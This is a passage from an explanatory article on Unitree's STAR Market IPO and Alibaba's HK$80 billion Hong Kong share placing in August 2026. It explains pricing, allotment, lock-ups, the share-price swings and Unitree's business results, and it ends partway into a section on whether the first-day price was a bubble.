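# China's AI fundraising in August 2026: Unitree's IPO and Alibaba's HK$80 billion share sale

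## What happened in China's AI fundraising in August 2026?

In August 2026 two Chinese technology companies together raised about US$11 billion by selling new shares, mostly to pay for artificial intelligence. Unitree, which makes humanoid and four-legged robots, raised 6.10 billion yuan (about US$0.9 billion) in an initial public offering (IPO) on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which they trade on an exchange. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, already had shares trading in New York and Hong Kong. It raised HK$80 billion (US$10.2 billion) through a placing, a quick sale of new shares to selected professional investors rather than to the public.

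Chu (2026), in *China's AI buildout bolstered by Unitree’s IPO, Alibaba's issuance*, covered both deals for the financial news site FinanceAsia. Chu wrote that AI fundraising in China had "gathered pace over the last week" as the country's large technology companies compete with US firms to build AI capabilities. According to the article's summary, Unitree's listing is a test of the appetite for humanoid robots and of whether the market for A-shares (shares of mainland Chinese companies traded in yuan in Shanghai, Shenzhen or Beijing) can widen its investor base, while Alibaba's money will go towards its AI ambitions. The article is dated 21 August, two days before Alibaba announced its sale, so FinanceAsia must have revised it after publication.

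It is fair to say that fundraising quickened that week, but mostly because of Alibaba, which accounted for about 92% of the combined sum. Unitree's buyers had already paid for their shares by 12 August, a week before the listing that drew attention.

The terms below come from the notice Unitree (2026) published on 7 August and Alibaba's 24 August filing with the Hong Kong exchange.

| | Unitree | Alibaba |
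|---|---|---|
| Type of sale | IPO | Placing |
| Venue | STAR Market, Shanghai | Hong Kong Stock Exchange |
| Price per share | 150.80 yuan (US$22.34) | HK$112.70 (US$14.38) |
| New shares sold | 40,446,434 | 710,000,000 |
| Raised before costs | 6.10 billion yuan (US$0.90 billion) | HK$80.0 billion (US$10.2 billion) |
| Raised after costs | 5.92 billion yuan (US$0.88 billion) | HK$79.7 billion (US$10.2 billion) |
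| New shares as part of the enlarged company | 10.00% | 3.57% |
| Stated use | AI models for robots, robot hardware, new products, a factory | "Full stack AI capabilities", including AI infrastructure |

Alibaba raised about eleven times as much money as Unitree by selling a stake roughly a third the size, because it is a much larger company. At the sale prices, Unitree was worth about 61 billion yuan (US$9 billion) and Alibaba about HK$2.24 trillion (US$286 billion).

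Unitree named four projects to fund with its IPO proceeds. They need 4.20 billion yuan in total, which is 1.7 billion less than the company received after costs. Alibaba committed all of its net proceeds to "full stack" AI, meaning everything from computing infrastructure to the applications customers use, but gave no breakdown.

### Timeline

- 20 March: The Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted Unitree's application for an IPO. Its listing committee approved the application on 1 June.
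- 5 to 7 August: Institutional investors submitted bids for Unitree's shares. The company and its lead bank, CITIC Securities, used the bids to set the price, and then published it.
- 10 August: Unitree opened subscriptions to institutions and to the public, for one day. Successful applicants had until 12 August to pay.
- 19 August: Unitree's shares began trading and closed the day 460% above the offer price.
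- 23 August, a Sunday: Alibaba (2026) announced that it proposed to place HK$80 billion of new shares, and it fixed the price the same day.
- 26 August: The date on which Alibaba expected the placing to close, meaning that investors would pay and receive their shares.
- 28 August: Alibaba's lawyers announced the finished deal in Simpson Thacher's *Alibaba Completes HK$80 Billion Placing of New Shares in Hong Kong* (2026). They called it the largest primary follow-on offering ever by a Hong Kong-listed company, that is, the largest sale of new shares by a company already on that exchange.

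### The two companies

Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in Hangzhou in 2016. From 2023 to 2025 the company sold 33,294 four-legged robots and 5,632 humanoids, nearly all of the humanoids in 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*. Revenue grew from 159 million yuan in 2023 to 1.70 billion yuan (US$252 million) in 2025, when about 44% came from abroad, including 18% from the United States. Gordon (2026), in *Unitree, famous for its dancing robots, surges by 460%*, noted that most of the robots go to research, although some Chinese technology companies and state-owned enterprises have begun to explore using humanoids in their operations. In late July 2026, less than a month before the listing, the United States banned foreign-made robots on national security grounds but exempted models already sold there. Unitree's backers include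 the AI developer DeepSeek, the internet company Tencent, and Alibaba, which also raised money in August.

Alibaba, founded in 1999, has about 600 times Unitree's revenue. It reported 1,024 billion yuan (about US$152 billion) for the year to March 2026. It runs online marketplaces and a cloud computing business, and it develops the Qwen family of AI models. In New York its stock trades as American depositary shares (ADSs), US-traded securities that each represent eight of Alibaba's ordinary shares. The company held its IPO there in 2014 and added a Hong Kong listing in 2019, according to Maples Group, its Cayman Islands counsel. AI is still a small part of Alibaba's sales. In the quarter to June 2026, AI-related products brought in 12.4 billion of its 269 billion yuan in revenue, or under 5%, based on figures in TechNode's *Alibaba's AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%*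 (2026). However, revenue from these products has grown at triple-digit rates for twelve quarters in a row.

### How a share sale brings in money

Lantern, an invented company, has 900 shares, all owned by its founders. In its IPO, it issues 100 new shares at 10 yuan each and receives 1,000 yuan. The founders still have their 900 shares, but there are now 1,000 in total, so their stake falls from 100% to 90%. This fall in existing holders' percentage when a company issues new shares is called dilution.

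On the first day of trading, the price climbs to 50 yuan, and someone who bought 10 shares in the IPO for 100 yuan sells them for 500. Another investor pays the seller that 500 yuan, so Lantern still has the same 1,000 yuan it had the day before. Unitree's shares likewise rose more than fivefold on 19 August without adding to the company's 6.10 billion yuan.

A year later, Lantern wants to build a factory, and its shares still trade at 50 yuan. Because the shares already have a public market price, Lantern does not need a long process to find one. In a sale called a placing, its banks telephone a few funds over a weekend and sell them 40 new shares at 45 yuan each, a discount that encourages them to buy so many at once. Lantern raises 1,800 yuan, more than in its IPO, for less than 4% of the company. So a high share price does help a company eventually, but only when it sells more shares.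 An investor with 100 shares now owns 9.6% of Lantern, down from 10%.

Whether that investor is worse off depends on the price of the new shares and on what Lantern does with the cash. A smaller stake in a company with a profitable new factory can be worth more than the old stake. But selling shares below the market price passes a little value from the old holders to the new ones. Alibaba's price was 8.4% below the previous Friday's close in Hong Kong, according to The Standard's *Alibaba shares fall 8 percent after HK$80 billion Hong Kong share sale*. The dilution was slight. The asset manager BlackRock held just over a billion Alibaba shares before and after the sale, and its stake fell from 5.26% to 5.07%.

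Both deals in August 2026 consisted entirely of new shares, so the companies received all the money raised, minus costs. In some IPOs, existing owners also sell shares and receive part of the money. When Alibaba (2014) priced its New York IPO at US$21.77 billion, the company was selling only 123 million of the 320 million ADSs on offer. About US$8.4 billion went to the company, before costs, and the rest went to earlier shareholders.

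The two kinds of sale also differ in speed. Unitree's shares began trading five months after the exchange accepted its application, while Alibaba scheduled its placing to close three days after announcing it.

### Terms for demand, supply and value

Banks selling shares record investors' bids in a list called the order book. Investors say how many shares they want and, in many deals, at what price. Eligible institutional bids for Unitree ranged from 15.20 to 154.88 yuan a share. When orders exceed the shares on offer, the sale is oversubscribed, and the banks state the excess as a multiple. Retail investors oversubscribed Unitree's offer more than 8,000 times, according to China Daily's *Unitree raises hopes of mega market debut* (2026). Applicants did not have to put down money when they applied, so the multiple is a better guide to how many people wanted a chance at the shares than to how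 much cash they had ready.

A lock-up is a promise not to sell or issue shares for a set period. DeepSeek was one of the strategic investors in Unitree's IPO, who received their shares by prior agreement. It promised to hold its shares for 36 months, while most of the others promised 12. Alibaba itself promised to issue no more shares, except under staff share schemes, until 90 days after its sale closed. The sale closed on 26 August, so that period ended on 24 November.

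Lock-ups shrink the free float, the shares that can be traded. Unitree had 404 million shares after its IPO, but the 364 million that existed beforehand were locked up, as were the 8 million that went to strategic investors and a tenth of those that went to other institutions. That left roughly 30 million shares, or about 7% of the company, available to trade on the first day.

The price-to-earnings ratio is a company's market value divided by its yearly net profit. Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree to debut on Shanghai market Wednesday* (2026) reported that Unitree's ratio was 219.23 at the offer price, against an average of 38.56 for Chinese makers of general equipment. Unitree's ratio is its market value of 60.99 billion yuan divided by its 2025 profit of 278 million yuan. One-off items reduced that profit. Without them it was 591 million yuan and the ratio was 103.25, which is why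 some accounts put Unitree's profit at about 280 million yuan and others, including Gordon's, at 600 million. Even the lower ratio makes sense only for buyers who expect profits to grow a lot.

Alibaba's cash flow is more telling than its profit. Accountants spread the cost of capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, over the years the assets are used. A company can therefore report a profit in a quarter when it spent far more cash than it took in. In the June quarter, Alibaba reported a net profit of 10.5 billion yuan, but it took in 22.9 billion yuan from its operations and spent 67.7 billion on capital expenditure. Its free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, was minus 44.7 billion yuan (US$6.6 billion), compared with minus 18.8 billion a year earlier.

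## How did Unitree sell its shares, and how strong was the demand?

Unitree sold its 40.4 million new shares at 150.80 yuan each to three groups: strategic investors chosen in advance, professional institutions, and members of the public, who entered a lottery. Demand was strong, and almost everyone who won shares paid for them. The public ordered more than 8,000 times the shares on offer, but much of that demand came from people expecting a quick profit.

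### Approval

A company needs two approvals to list on the STAR Market. The Shanghai Stock Exchange examines the application, and then the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the mainland's securities regulator, decides whether to register the offering.

After a preliminary review, the exchange accepted Unitree's application in March and put two rounds of questions to the company. The listing committee approved the application in June, 73 days after acceptance, not counting the preliminary review. This was the fastest approval in recent years for an advanced-technology company seeking to list A-shares, according to Science and Technology Daily's *73天!宇树科技,IPO过会* (2026).

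The CSRC announced on 2 July that it had approved Unitree's IPO registration, valid for 12 months (China Daily, *Unitree gets regulatory nod for landmark IPO*, 2026). Unitree published its prospectus on 31 July and took orders on 10 August.

### How Unitree and its bank set the price

Unitree fixed the number of shares first and then asked institutions what they would pay. Chinese notices call this the "offline" part of a sale, although institutions bid through the exchange's internet platform. Between 9:30 and 15:00 on 5 August, fund managers entered a price and a number of shares, from 500,000 to 12.5 million, for each fund or account they ran.

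In those five and a half hours, 367 firms bid for 73.74 billion shares, about 180 times as many as Unitree would have in total after the IPO. CITIC Securities, the lead bank, then narrowed the list, according to Unitree's 7 August notice.

| Stage | Accounts left | Shares they bid for |
|---|---|---|
| All bids | 12,161 | 73.74 billion |
| After removing invalid bids | 12,141 | 73.67 billion |
| After removing the highest bids | 11,689 | 71.46 billion |
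| After removing bids below 150.80 yuan | 11,052 | 67.78 billion |

The invalid bids came from 20 accounts. Some had not passed the bank's document check, and the rules barred the others from buying. Next, CITIC and Unitree removed every bid above 152.94 yuan and the smaller bids at that price. These made up 2.99% of the shares bid for, just under the 3% limit for this step. Removing the highest bids discourages institutions from bidding far too high just to secure shares.

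The bids left at that point were for 71.46 billion shares, 2,760.67 times the 25.9 million initially reserved for institutions. Most reports quoted this multiple, but it includes 637 accounts whose bids turned out to be too low. Without them, the multiple is 2,618.

Unitree and CITIC set the price at 150.80 yuan a share. This was slightly below 152.15 yuan, the lowest of the four figures they considered: the median and average of all remaining bids, and the median and average of those from mutual funds, pension funds, insurers and foreign institutions only.

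The bids were close together, with about 92% of the eligible demand between 150.80 and 152.94 yuan, a range of 1.4%. Independent estimates of a young robot maker's value would probably vary more, so the bidding rules are the likelier explanation. An institution gets no shares if it bids too low or among the highest, and everyone in between pays the same price. Institutions therefore have a reason to guess what others will bid. The inquiry showed that hundreds of firms wanted shares at about 150 yuan, but not what each of them thought the shares were worth.

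The bids were still well above what some had expected. Just before the price came out, Chinese investment banks widely estimated that Unitree could be worth more than 40 billion yuan, or about 100 yuan a share, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026).

### Who got the shares

| | Strategic investors | Institutions ("offline") | Public ("online") |
|---|---|---|---|
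| Shares initially reserved | 8.09 million | 25.89 million | 6.47 million |
| Shares finally allotted | 8.09 million | 22.65 million | 9.71 million |
| Part of the whole offer | 20% | 56% | 24% |
| Value at the offer price | 1.22 billion yuan (US$181 million) | 3.42 billion yuan (US$506 million) | 1.46 billion yuan (US$217 million) |
| Lock-up | 12 to 36 months | 6 months for a tenth of the shares | None |

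The public's portion grew by half because a rule shifts shares from institutions to the public when public demand is high. If public orders exceed 50 times the shares reserved for the public, institutions give up 5% of all the shares outside the strategic portion. Above 100 times, they give up 10%, the maximum. Public orders for Unitree came to 8,288.82 times the reserved shares, so 3.236 million shares moved to the public. Institutions still ended up with more than twice as many shares as the public.

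The strategic investors were a mixed group, as the allotment list that Unitree published on 12 August shows.

| Strategic investor | Shares | Cost (million yuan) | Lock-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree executives and key staff, first plan | 1,356,100 | 204.5 | 12 months |
| Unitree executives and key staff, second plan | 444,297 | 67.0 | 36 months |
| National Social Security Fund | 933,402 | 140.8 | 12 months |
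| DeepSeek | 933,399 | 140.8 | 36 months |
| Kunlun Capital, part of China National Petroleum | 903,290 | 136.2 | 12 months |
| An investment arm of China Southern Power Grid | 903,290 | 136.2 | 12 months |
| Tianyi Capital, part of China Telecom | 903,290 | 136.2 | 12 months |
| Shanghai Qishan Investment | 903,290 | 136.2 | At least 12 months |
| CITIC Securities Investment | 808,928 | 122.0 | 24 months |

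Shanghai Qishan's lock-up lasts until 36 months after a Tencent subsidiary first acquired Unitree shares or 12 months after the listing, whichever is later.

Unitree's staff were the largest buyers in this group, investing 271.5 million yuan through the two plans, the maximum allowed. CITIC's investment arm had to buy shares because STAR Market rules require an affiliate of the lead bank to take part of the offer. For sales above 5 billion yuan, it must buy 2%, up to a limit of 1 billion yuan. It has to hold the shares for two years, which gives the bank some reason not to set the price too high. CITIC also earned an underwriting fee of 141 million yuan, more than the 122 million it had to invest.

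Unitree's criteria for the companies on the list favoured customers that could place large orders, AI developers that could work with it on models, and industrial groups whose contacts would make it cheaper to find buyers. Investors that were also potential customers were supposed to give Unitree's robots priority in testing and purchasing if the terms were comparable with those of rivals. If the oil, power or telecoms groups later buy many robots, those orders will be weaker evidence of general demand than orders from companies that own no Unitree shares.

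The strategic investors made the firmest commitment of the three groups. They had to pay in full by 5 August, the day before Unitree fixed the price, and CITIC later refunded any excess. They also gave up the right to sell on the first day. Strategic investors other than the staff plans and CITIC put in 826 million yuan (US$122 million) on these terms.

About 30 million shares could trade from the first day. The next 2.27 million, the tenth of the institutions' shares that was locked up, become tradable in February 2027. Most of the strategic investors can sell from August 2027. Pre-IPO shareholders have lock-ups of either 36 months or at least 12 months, according to Unitree's listing notice.

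### Why 8,000 times is not 8,000 times the money

To apply for Unitree shares, ordinary investors needed permission to trade on the STAR Market and had to have held an average of at least 10,000 yuan (about US$1,500) in Shanghai-listed shares over 20 trading days. Each 5,000 yuan of those shares let them apply for one lot of 500 Unitree shares, up to 12 lots.

The exchange gave every lot a number. On 11 August, Unitree and CITIC held a draw in Shanghai, with notaries present, to pick the winning final digits. For example, any number ending in 3426 won. Each of the 19,414 winning numbers entitled its holder to buy 500 shares.

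About 9.78 million accounts applied for 53.64 billion shares, according to *A股人形机器人第一股宇树科技中签结果公布* (2026) in the Chongqing newspaper 重庆商报. The average was almost 5,500 shares per account and the maximum was 6,000, so most applicants asked for as many as they could.

Investors could apply for large amounts of stock without putting down any cash or having the money to pay for it. A full application was for shares worth 904,800 yuan (US$134,000), but the applicant needed to hold only 60,000 yuan of other shares. Filling every request would have cost applicants about 8.1 trillion yuan (US$1.2 trillion), roughly eight times Alibaba's annual revenue. Applicants who won shares in the draw owed 75,400 yuan (US$11,200) per lot, due the next day.

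Winning applicants could also decline to pay for their shares. An investor who fails to pay three times within 12 months can't apply for new shares for six months, but a single failure brings no such ban. Unitree reported that winners left only 8,734 shares unpaid, or 0.09% of the public's portion, and CITIC bought those. Institutions paid for all the shares they received. These payment figures are better evidence of demand than the order multiples, although they cover only the small number of shares that buyers were allotted.

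The institutions' multiple has the same weakness. A fund could not bid for more than its assets would cover, but it did not have to set money aside. Institutions received about 0.033% of the shares they applied for. An account that bid for the maximum of 12.5 million shares, worth 1.9 billion yuan, received roughly 4,200 shares, worth about 630,000 yuan. A fund manager who expects such a small allotment has an incentive to ask for far more shares than the fund wants, and when all the others do the same, the allotment shrinks further.

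The multiple depends heavily on the size of the offer, as a comparison with the memory-chip maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) shows. CXMT's STAR Market IPO in July drew 9.43 million public accounts. Unitree's drew only 4% more, but its allotment rate of 0.0181% was about one twenty-sixth of CXMT's 0.47% because CXMT had far more stock to sell. CXMT raised US$8.6 billion, according to *Unitree vs. Shein* (Gordon, 2026). Unitree's record-low rate on the STAR Market therefore owes more to its small offer than to unusual enthusiasm for robots.

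### What an application was worth

Large first-day gains in earlier IPOs probably explain why nearly ten million accounts applied. By mid-August, new A-shares in 2026 had risen by an average of 276% on their first day, according to 重庆商报, and CXMT had risen by as much as 530%.

The expected value of an application is the profit on a winning lot multiplied by the chance of winning. At the allotment rate of 0.01809759%, about one number in 5,526 won. If Unitree's shares had risen by the 2026 average, a winning lot would have gained 208,000 yuan. Divided by 5,526, that is about 38 yuan (US$5.60) for each number, or about 452 yuan (US$67) for a full application with 12 numbers.

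A winner's actual gain was larger, at about 475,000 yuan when Unitree's shares first traded at 1,100 yuan, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics opens 629.44% higher per share on Shanghai Stock Exchange* (2026).

| Selling price assumed | Profit on a winning lot | Average per number | Average per full application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first-day gain in 2026 (276%) | 208,000 yuan | 38 yuan | 452 yuan |
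| Unitree's first close (460% gain) | 347,000 yuan | 63 yuan | 753 yuan |
| Unitree's opening price (629% gain) | 475,000 yuan | 86 yuan | 1,031 yuan |

These are averages before trading costs. Even with 12 numbers, an applicant had only about a 1 in 460 chance of winning anything, so nearly everyone got nothing. Applying was free, so any reasonable chance of a profit made it worthwhile, even though applicants did not know the exact odds beforehand.

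Unitree warned that its shares could fall below the offer price, so winners risked losing money. But the public's shares had no lock-up, and winners could sell on the first morning of trading, so it made sense to apply even for people who doubted the company's future or had no opinion about humanoid robots.

### What Unitree will do with the money

Unitree needed 4.20 billion yuan (US$622 million) for its four projects, which it could have raised by selling its shares at about 104 yuan each. It had fixed the number of shares in advance, so selling them at the higher price of 150.80 yuan raised more money but did not reduce the stake it sold.

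The offering cost 182 million yuan, or 3% of the gross proceeds, mostly for CITIC's underwriting fee. The remaining proceeds exceeded what the projects need by 1.72 billion yuan (US$254 million), or 41%.

The largest of the four projects is research on AI models for robots, at about 2 billion yuan. The March version of the prospectus set aside some of the IPO money for a headquarters, according to Huanqiu's *宇树科技冲A前夕* (2026). By the June hearing in the exchange's review, Unitree had decided to build the headquarters with its own funds and spend all the planned IPO money on research, products and manufacturing.

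The emphasis on models addresses a weakness that Unitree acknowledged in its prospectus. It had concentrated on robot bodies and motion control, and had invested relatively little in the large models that would let a robot understand its surroundings and handle unfamiliar tasks. It had also not collected data or trained robots in factories on a large scale, while competitors such as Agibot were speeding up their data collection. Even so, the model project accounts for slightly less than half of the planned spending and about a third of the money Unitree received, and much of the money is for making machines.

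CSRC rules that took effect in June 2025 allow a listed company to spend a surplus like Unitree's on existing or new projects, or on buying back and cancelling its own shares. The company may not use it to repay bank loans or to permanently increase its working capital.

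## Why did Unitree's shares rise 460% in a day and then lose half their peak value?

Unitree's shares rose 460% on 19 August mainly because the company had sold them for far less than other investors would pay, as usually happens in Chinese IPOs. Enthusiasm for AI and a small supply of tradable shares probably pushed the price even higher. Over the next eight weeks the shares fell to 63% below their peak, although Unitree's business changed much less than its share price. They have since recovered much of the loss, closing at about 746 yuan on 1 December, almost five times the offer price.

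### The share price from August to December

Trading opened on 19 August at 1,100 yuan, which remains the peak. The shares closed that day at 845 yuan, valuing the company at 342 billion yuan (US$51 billion). The US$66 billion valuation that Gordon reported matches the opening price.

On the second day the shares fell 18.7% to 687 yuan (Global Times, *Unitree Robotics shares plunge 18% on 2nd trading day*, 2026). They lost another 10.3% on 24 August (Yicai Global, *Chinese Robot Maker Unitree Loses Nearly USD15 Billion in Market Cap*, 2026). That left Unitree worth less than the US robot maker Figure AI, which private investors had valued at US$39 billion. On 2 September the shares dropped below 550 yuan, half their peak (Gasgoo, *Unitree Stock Price "Halves"*, 2026). They hit their low of 404.03 yuan on 15 October and were back at 761.01 yuan by 10 November (Gasgoo, *Unitree Stock Extends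 Rebound, Briefly Touching 809 Yuan*, 2026).

The recovery was uneven. On 23 November the shares rose more than 10% to 651.89 yuan (卢, *持续拉升，宇树科技涨超10%，市值超2600亿元*, 2026), which implies a close below 593 yuan the previous Friday. A week later they rose nearly 10% in one session but lost almost all of that gain by early afternoon (东方财富网, *宇树科技差0.03元翻绿！股价午后快速回落*, 2026). At midday on 1 December they were at 747.12 yuan, down 7.87% (林, *人形机器人第一股跌幅一度超9% 大跌事出有因？*, 2026). They ended the day down 8.04%, which implies a close of about 746 yuan.

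| 2026 | Share price (yuan) | Gain on the offer price | Value of the company (billion yuan) | Value divided by 2025 profit without one-off items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 150.80 | – | 61 | 103 |
| 19 August, open | 1,100 | 629% | 445 | 753 |
| 19 August, close | 845 | 460% | 342 | 579 |
| 20 August, close | 687 | 356% | 278 | 470 |
| 2 September, during trading | about 550 | 265% | 222 | 377 |
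| 15 October, low | 404.03 | 168% | 163 | 277 |
| 10 November, close | 761.01 | 405% | 308 | 521 |
| 1 December, close | about 746 | 395% | 302 | 511 |

The last column shows Unitree's price-to-earnings ratio without one-off items. On full net profit, the ratio was 219 at the offer price. By the first close, the share price had risen to 5.6 times the offer price while the profits used in the calculation stayed the same, so the ratio rose to 579 without one-off items and 1,228 on full net profit.

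At a share price of 746 yuan, Unitree would need to earn about 7.8 billion yuan a year for its price-to-earnings ratio to match the 38.56 average for general equipment makers. That is 13 times what it earned in 2025, excluding one-off items.

### Who gained and who lost

Unitree sold 40.4 million shares at 150.80 yuan each, and they closed 694.20 yuan higher on the first day. The total difference was 28.1 billion yuan (US$4.2 billion), or 4.6 times what the company raised.

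That gain went to the investors who got shares in the IPO. Institutions had a paper profit of about 15.7 billion yuan, members of the public 6.7 billion, and strategic investors 5.6 billion. The strategic investors' shares were still locked up.

The people and funds that owned Unitree before the IPO bore the cost. At 845 yuan a share, Unitree could have raised the same 6.10 billion yuan by selling 7.2 million shares, and its earlier owners would have kept 98% of the company instead of 90%. Still, the founder, Wang Xingxing, owns about a fifth of Unitree, and his wealth on paper passed US$12 billion, according to *Unitree, China robot maker, surges in stock market debut amid AI boom* (2026) on ChinaTechNews. The 28 billion yuan overstates what Unitree gave up, because only about 30 million shares could trade that day and the company would probably have struggled to sell 40 million more at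 845 yuan.

First-day buyers in the market did much worse. According to Gasgoo's figures, they spent 23.16 billion yuan on 85.28% of the free float. They bought about 25.7 million shares at an average of roughly 903 yuan, above the closing price. A buyer who paid that average and held on was down 6% at the end of the day, 55% at the October low and 17% on 1 December.

A-share rules do not let investors resell shares on the day they buy them, so each share could be sold only once on 19 August, and nearly all the sellers must have received their shares in the IPO. Together they made a cash profit of about 19 billion yuan (US$2.9 billion). The public held only 9.7 million of the tradable shares, so even if all of those were sold, institutions must have sold at least 16 million of the 20.4 million shares they were free to sell, or 78%. The professional investors who bid about 150 yuan in early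 August were mostly unwilling to keep the shares at 900, which fits the view that much of the demand for the IPO came from people seeking a quick profit.

### Why the first day was so extreme

Much of the gain was normal for a new Chinese listing. Over the past three years, new Chinese shares have risen by an average of 226% on their first day (Dina, 2026, *China's robot champion rose 460%. Then it fell 45%*). If Unitree's shares had risen by the 2026 average of 276%, they would have reached 567 yuan. CXMT, which listed on 27 July, also rose 460%.

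Gordon attributed these jumps to regulators, who try to keep IPO valuations low so that small investors don't lose money if a new company disappoints. China Daily reported before Unitree's debut that some institutions predicted an explosive first day. Even at its October low, the share price was 2.7 times the offer price. All of this suggests that the offer price of 150.80 yuan was well below what investors would pay, although it was already high relative to Unitree's earnings.

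Underpricing on the usual scale still leaves the gap between 567 yuan and 845 unexplained. A popular explanation is the small free float. *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week* (Ma, 2026) cites analysts who said that strong demand met a small supply because only about 7% of the company could trade. This is plausible but incomplete. The free float has stayed the same size since then, because the next lock-up does not end until February 2027, yet the price has more than halved and then nearly doubled. A small float makes the price swing further in both directions, but it doesn't explain which way the price moves. CXMT's shares also rose just as much, even though it sold far more stock.

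The trading rules explain the speed of the rise better than its size. STAR Market shares have no daily price limit for their first five trading days, and after that they can't move more than 20% in a day. If the 20% limit had applied from the start, Unitree's shares would have needed at least ten trading days to rise from 150.80 to 845 yuan. The limit would not have reduced the drops of 18.7% and 10.3%, which were both within it.

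A shortage of short sellers may also have helped push the price up. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less, so people who think a price is too high can push it down without owning any shares. Few Unitree shares were in circulation and their owners were keen to sell, so there were probably few to borrow, though confirming this would take figures on how many shares traders borrowed. Ordinary selling was enough to bring the price down the next day.

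There was plenty of enthusiasm about robots. Two days before the listing, Unitree unveiled a robot called "Superman", which it said could jump more than two metres and run at 45 kilometres an hour. Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, told Ma that the early valuation reflected confidence in the industry's future and some speculation. But CXMT, which makes memory chips, had the same first-day gain, so investors were probably excited about AI and Chinese technology in general, including robots.

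### Why the price fell and then recovered

The simplest reason for the fall is that the opening price depended on a rush of buyers that could not last. Hu pointed out that some holders also wanted to lock in their gains. Shen Meng of the investment bank Chanson & Co. told Yicai Global that the price also fell because a series of large IPOs had left less money for other shares and investors were moving from one industry to another.

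Bad publicity played a smaller part. Unitree's robots won no medals at the World Humanoid Robot Games on 23 August, and a rival's robot beat the high-jump record that Unitree had announced just before its listing. The shares fell 10.3% the next day. But they had already closed at 672.41 yuan on the Friday before the games, 20% below their first-day close, according to 东方财富网's *被反超！宇树科技跌至全球人形机器人市值榜第二* (2026).

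Gasgoo linked the recovery to a general rally in robot shares and to good news about Unitree. In a paper dated 4 November, Apple researchers described HALO, a control system for humanoid robots that they had tested on Unitree's G1. HALO succeeded in 91% of 360 trials across six real settings that the robot had not already mapped. A few days later, 胡 (2026) reported in *宇树科技盘中市值重回3000亿元* that Unitree planned a joint venture in industrial robots with two subsidiaries of China National Petroleum.

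The news came too late to explain most of the rise. The shares had already reached 698.58 yuan on 26 October, according to 第一财经's *宇树科技股价大涨近12%* (2026). By then, nine days before Apple's paper, they had made more than four fifths of their gain from the October low to the 10 November close. The rally in robot shares better explains the rise. The joint venture is also weaker evidence of outside demand than it looks, because one of the two subsidiaries, Kunlun Capital, was a strategic investor in Unitree's IPO.

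The 8.04% fall in Unitree's shares on 1 December had a clearer cause. The evening before, China's commerce ministry and customs authority had announced export controls on some legged robots, starting on 29 December. Exporters will need a licence for the robots covered, but the rules do not ban sales abroad (吕, 2026, *机器人出口管制将实施，宇树等相关概念股走弱*). Part of the drop was due to the wider market. The STAR 50, an index of large companies on the STAR Market, fell 3.54% that day (金融界, 2026, *A股收评*), about 4.5 percentage points less than Unitree.

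### How the business was doing

Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025, which gave it the largest share of the world market, at 32.4%, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree surges 629.44 pct on Shanghai market debut* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it shipped around 5,900, more than in all of 2025, but its rival AgiBot shipped about 8,400, according to industry figures that Ma cited. Worldwide shipments in those six months were about 19,100, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Unitree therefore lost first place even though its share of a much larger market was roughly unchanged, at 31%.

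Sales have grown quickly in 2026, while profit without one-off items has fallen in every quarter.

| 2026 | Revenue (million yuan) | Change on a year earlier | Profit without one-off items (million yuan) | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 423 | +68% | 40 | −53% |
| April to June | 729 | +39% | about 204 | about −6% |
| July to September | 665 | +70% | about 105 | about −18% |
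| Nine months | 1,817 | +55.7% | 349 | −18.8% |

Unitree reports some of these figures only as running totals, so the second-quarter numbers and the third-quarter profit come from subtracting one total from the next.

Revenue growth has slowed a lot from 333% in 2025, although it picked up again in the third quarter. Profit excluding one-off items fell from about 37% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025 to 19% in the same period of 2026.

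Unitree's profit fell because it spent more on research. Research spending almost tripled to 263 million yuan in the nine months, according to 林, an increase of about 173 million. Profit without one-off items fell by about 81 million, so it would have risen if research spending had stayed the same and nothing else had changed. Higher research spending is a better reason for falling profit than weak sales or price cuts would be, provided the research leads to robots that more customers want.

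The company's full net profit looks much better. It rose 270.5% in the nine months, to 387 million yuan, but mostly because a large one-off charge for staff shares had reduced the 2025 figure.

Most customers do not yet use Unitree's robots for everyday work. Research institutions provided more than 70% of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to reports citing the Japanese bank Nomura. Research, education and entertainment also made up more than 70% of its four-legged robot shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. Unitree sells more four-legged robots than any other company, but it ranks only fourth among suppliers to industry. *出口管制来了，宇树们的海外生意还好做吗？* (易, 2026) gives these shipment figures and puts the company's 2025 sales at 868 million yuan for humanoids and 698 million yuan for four-legged robots.

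By 易's figures, the United States accounted for 13.3% of Unitree's sales in 2025, down from 19.5% in 2024. Sales abroad, including the United States, made up about 44% of the 2025 total. Gordon's figure of 18% for 2025 is close to the US share in 2023, so it is probably out of date.

Unitree now faces restrictions from two governments on its foreign sales. The US ban does not affect its current main models, but new ones will need an exemption or a conditional approval. 钛媒体's *宇树科技：FCC相关禁令不会影响公司现有主要产品* reported that the company added this warning to its prospectus on 31 July. Because models in this industry become outdated quickly, the ban could cost Unitree more each year. Morningstar's Kangyuxiao Li also warned that the company could lose useful feedback from American customers.

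China's export controls matter less for now. They apply to legged robots that meet any one of seven technical thresholds, such as a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour or a range of 15 kilometres. Some of Unitree's industrial four-legged robots may meet one, but most humanoids do not. The rules also cover some related software and technology. Morgan Stanley estimated that industrial four-legged robots would provide about 10% of Unitree's revenue in 2026, and some of those sales are in China. After adjusting for the wider market, the fall in the share price on 1 December was about what it would be if investors expected Unitree to lose half of that business. This looks pessimistic for a licensing rule, unless investors also feared further restrictions.

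### Was it a bubble?

Dong Baozhen, who chairs the Beijing asset manager Lingtong Shengtai, thought the first-day price was a mistake. He told Reuters, in remarks that Dina reported, that the offer price and the first-day price were so far apart that "either one of them must be wrong". In his view, investors had got carried away by the story of a technological revolution, and such bubbles always burst.

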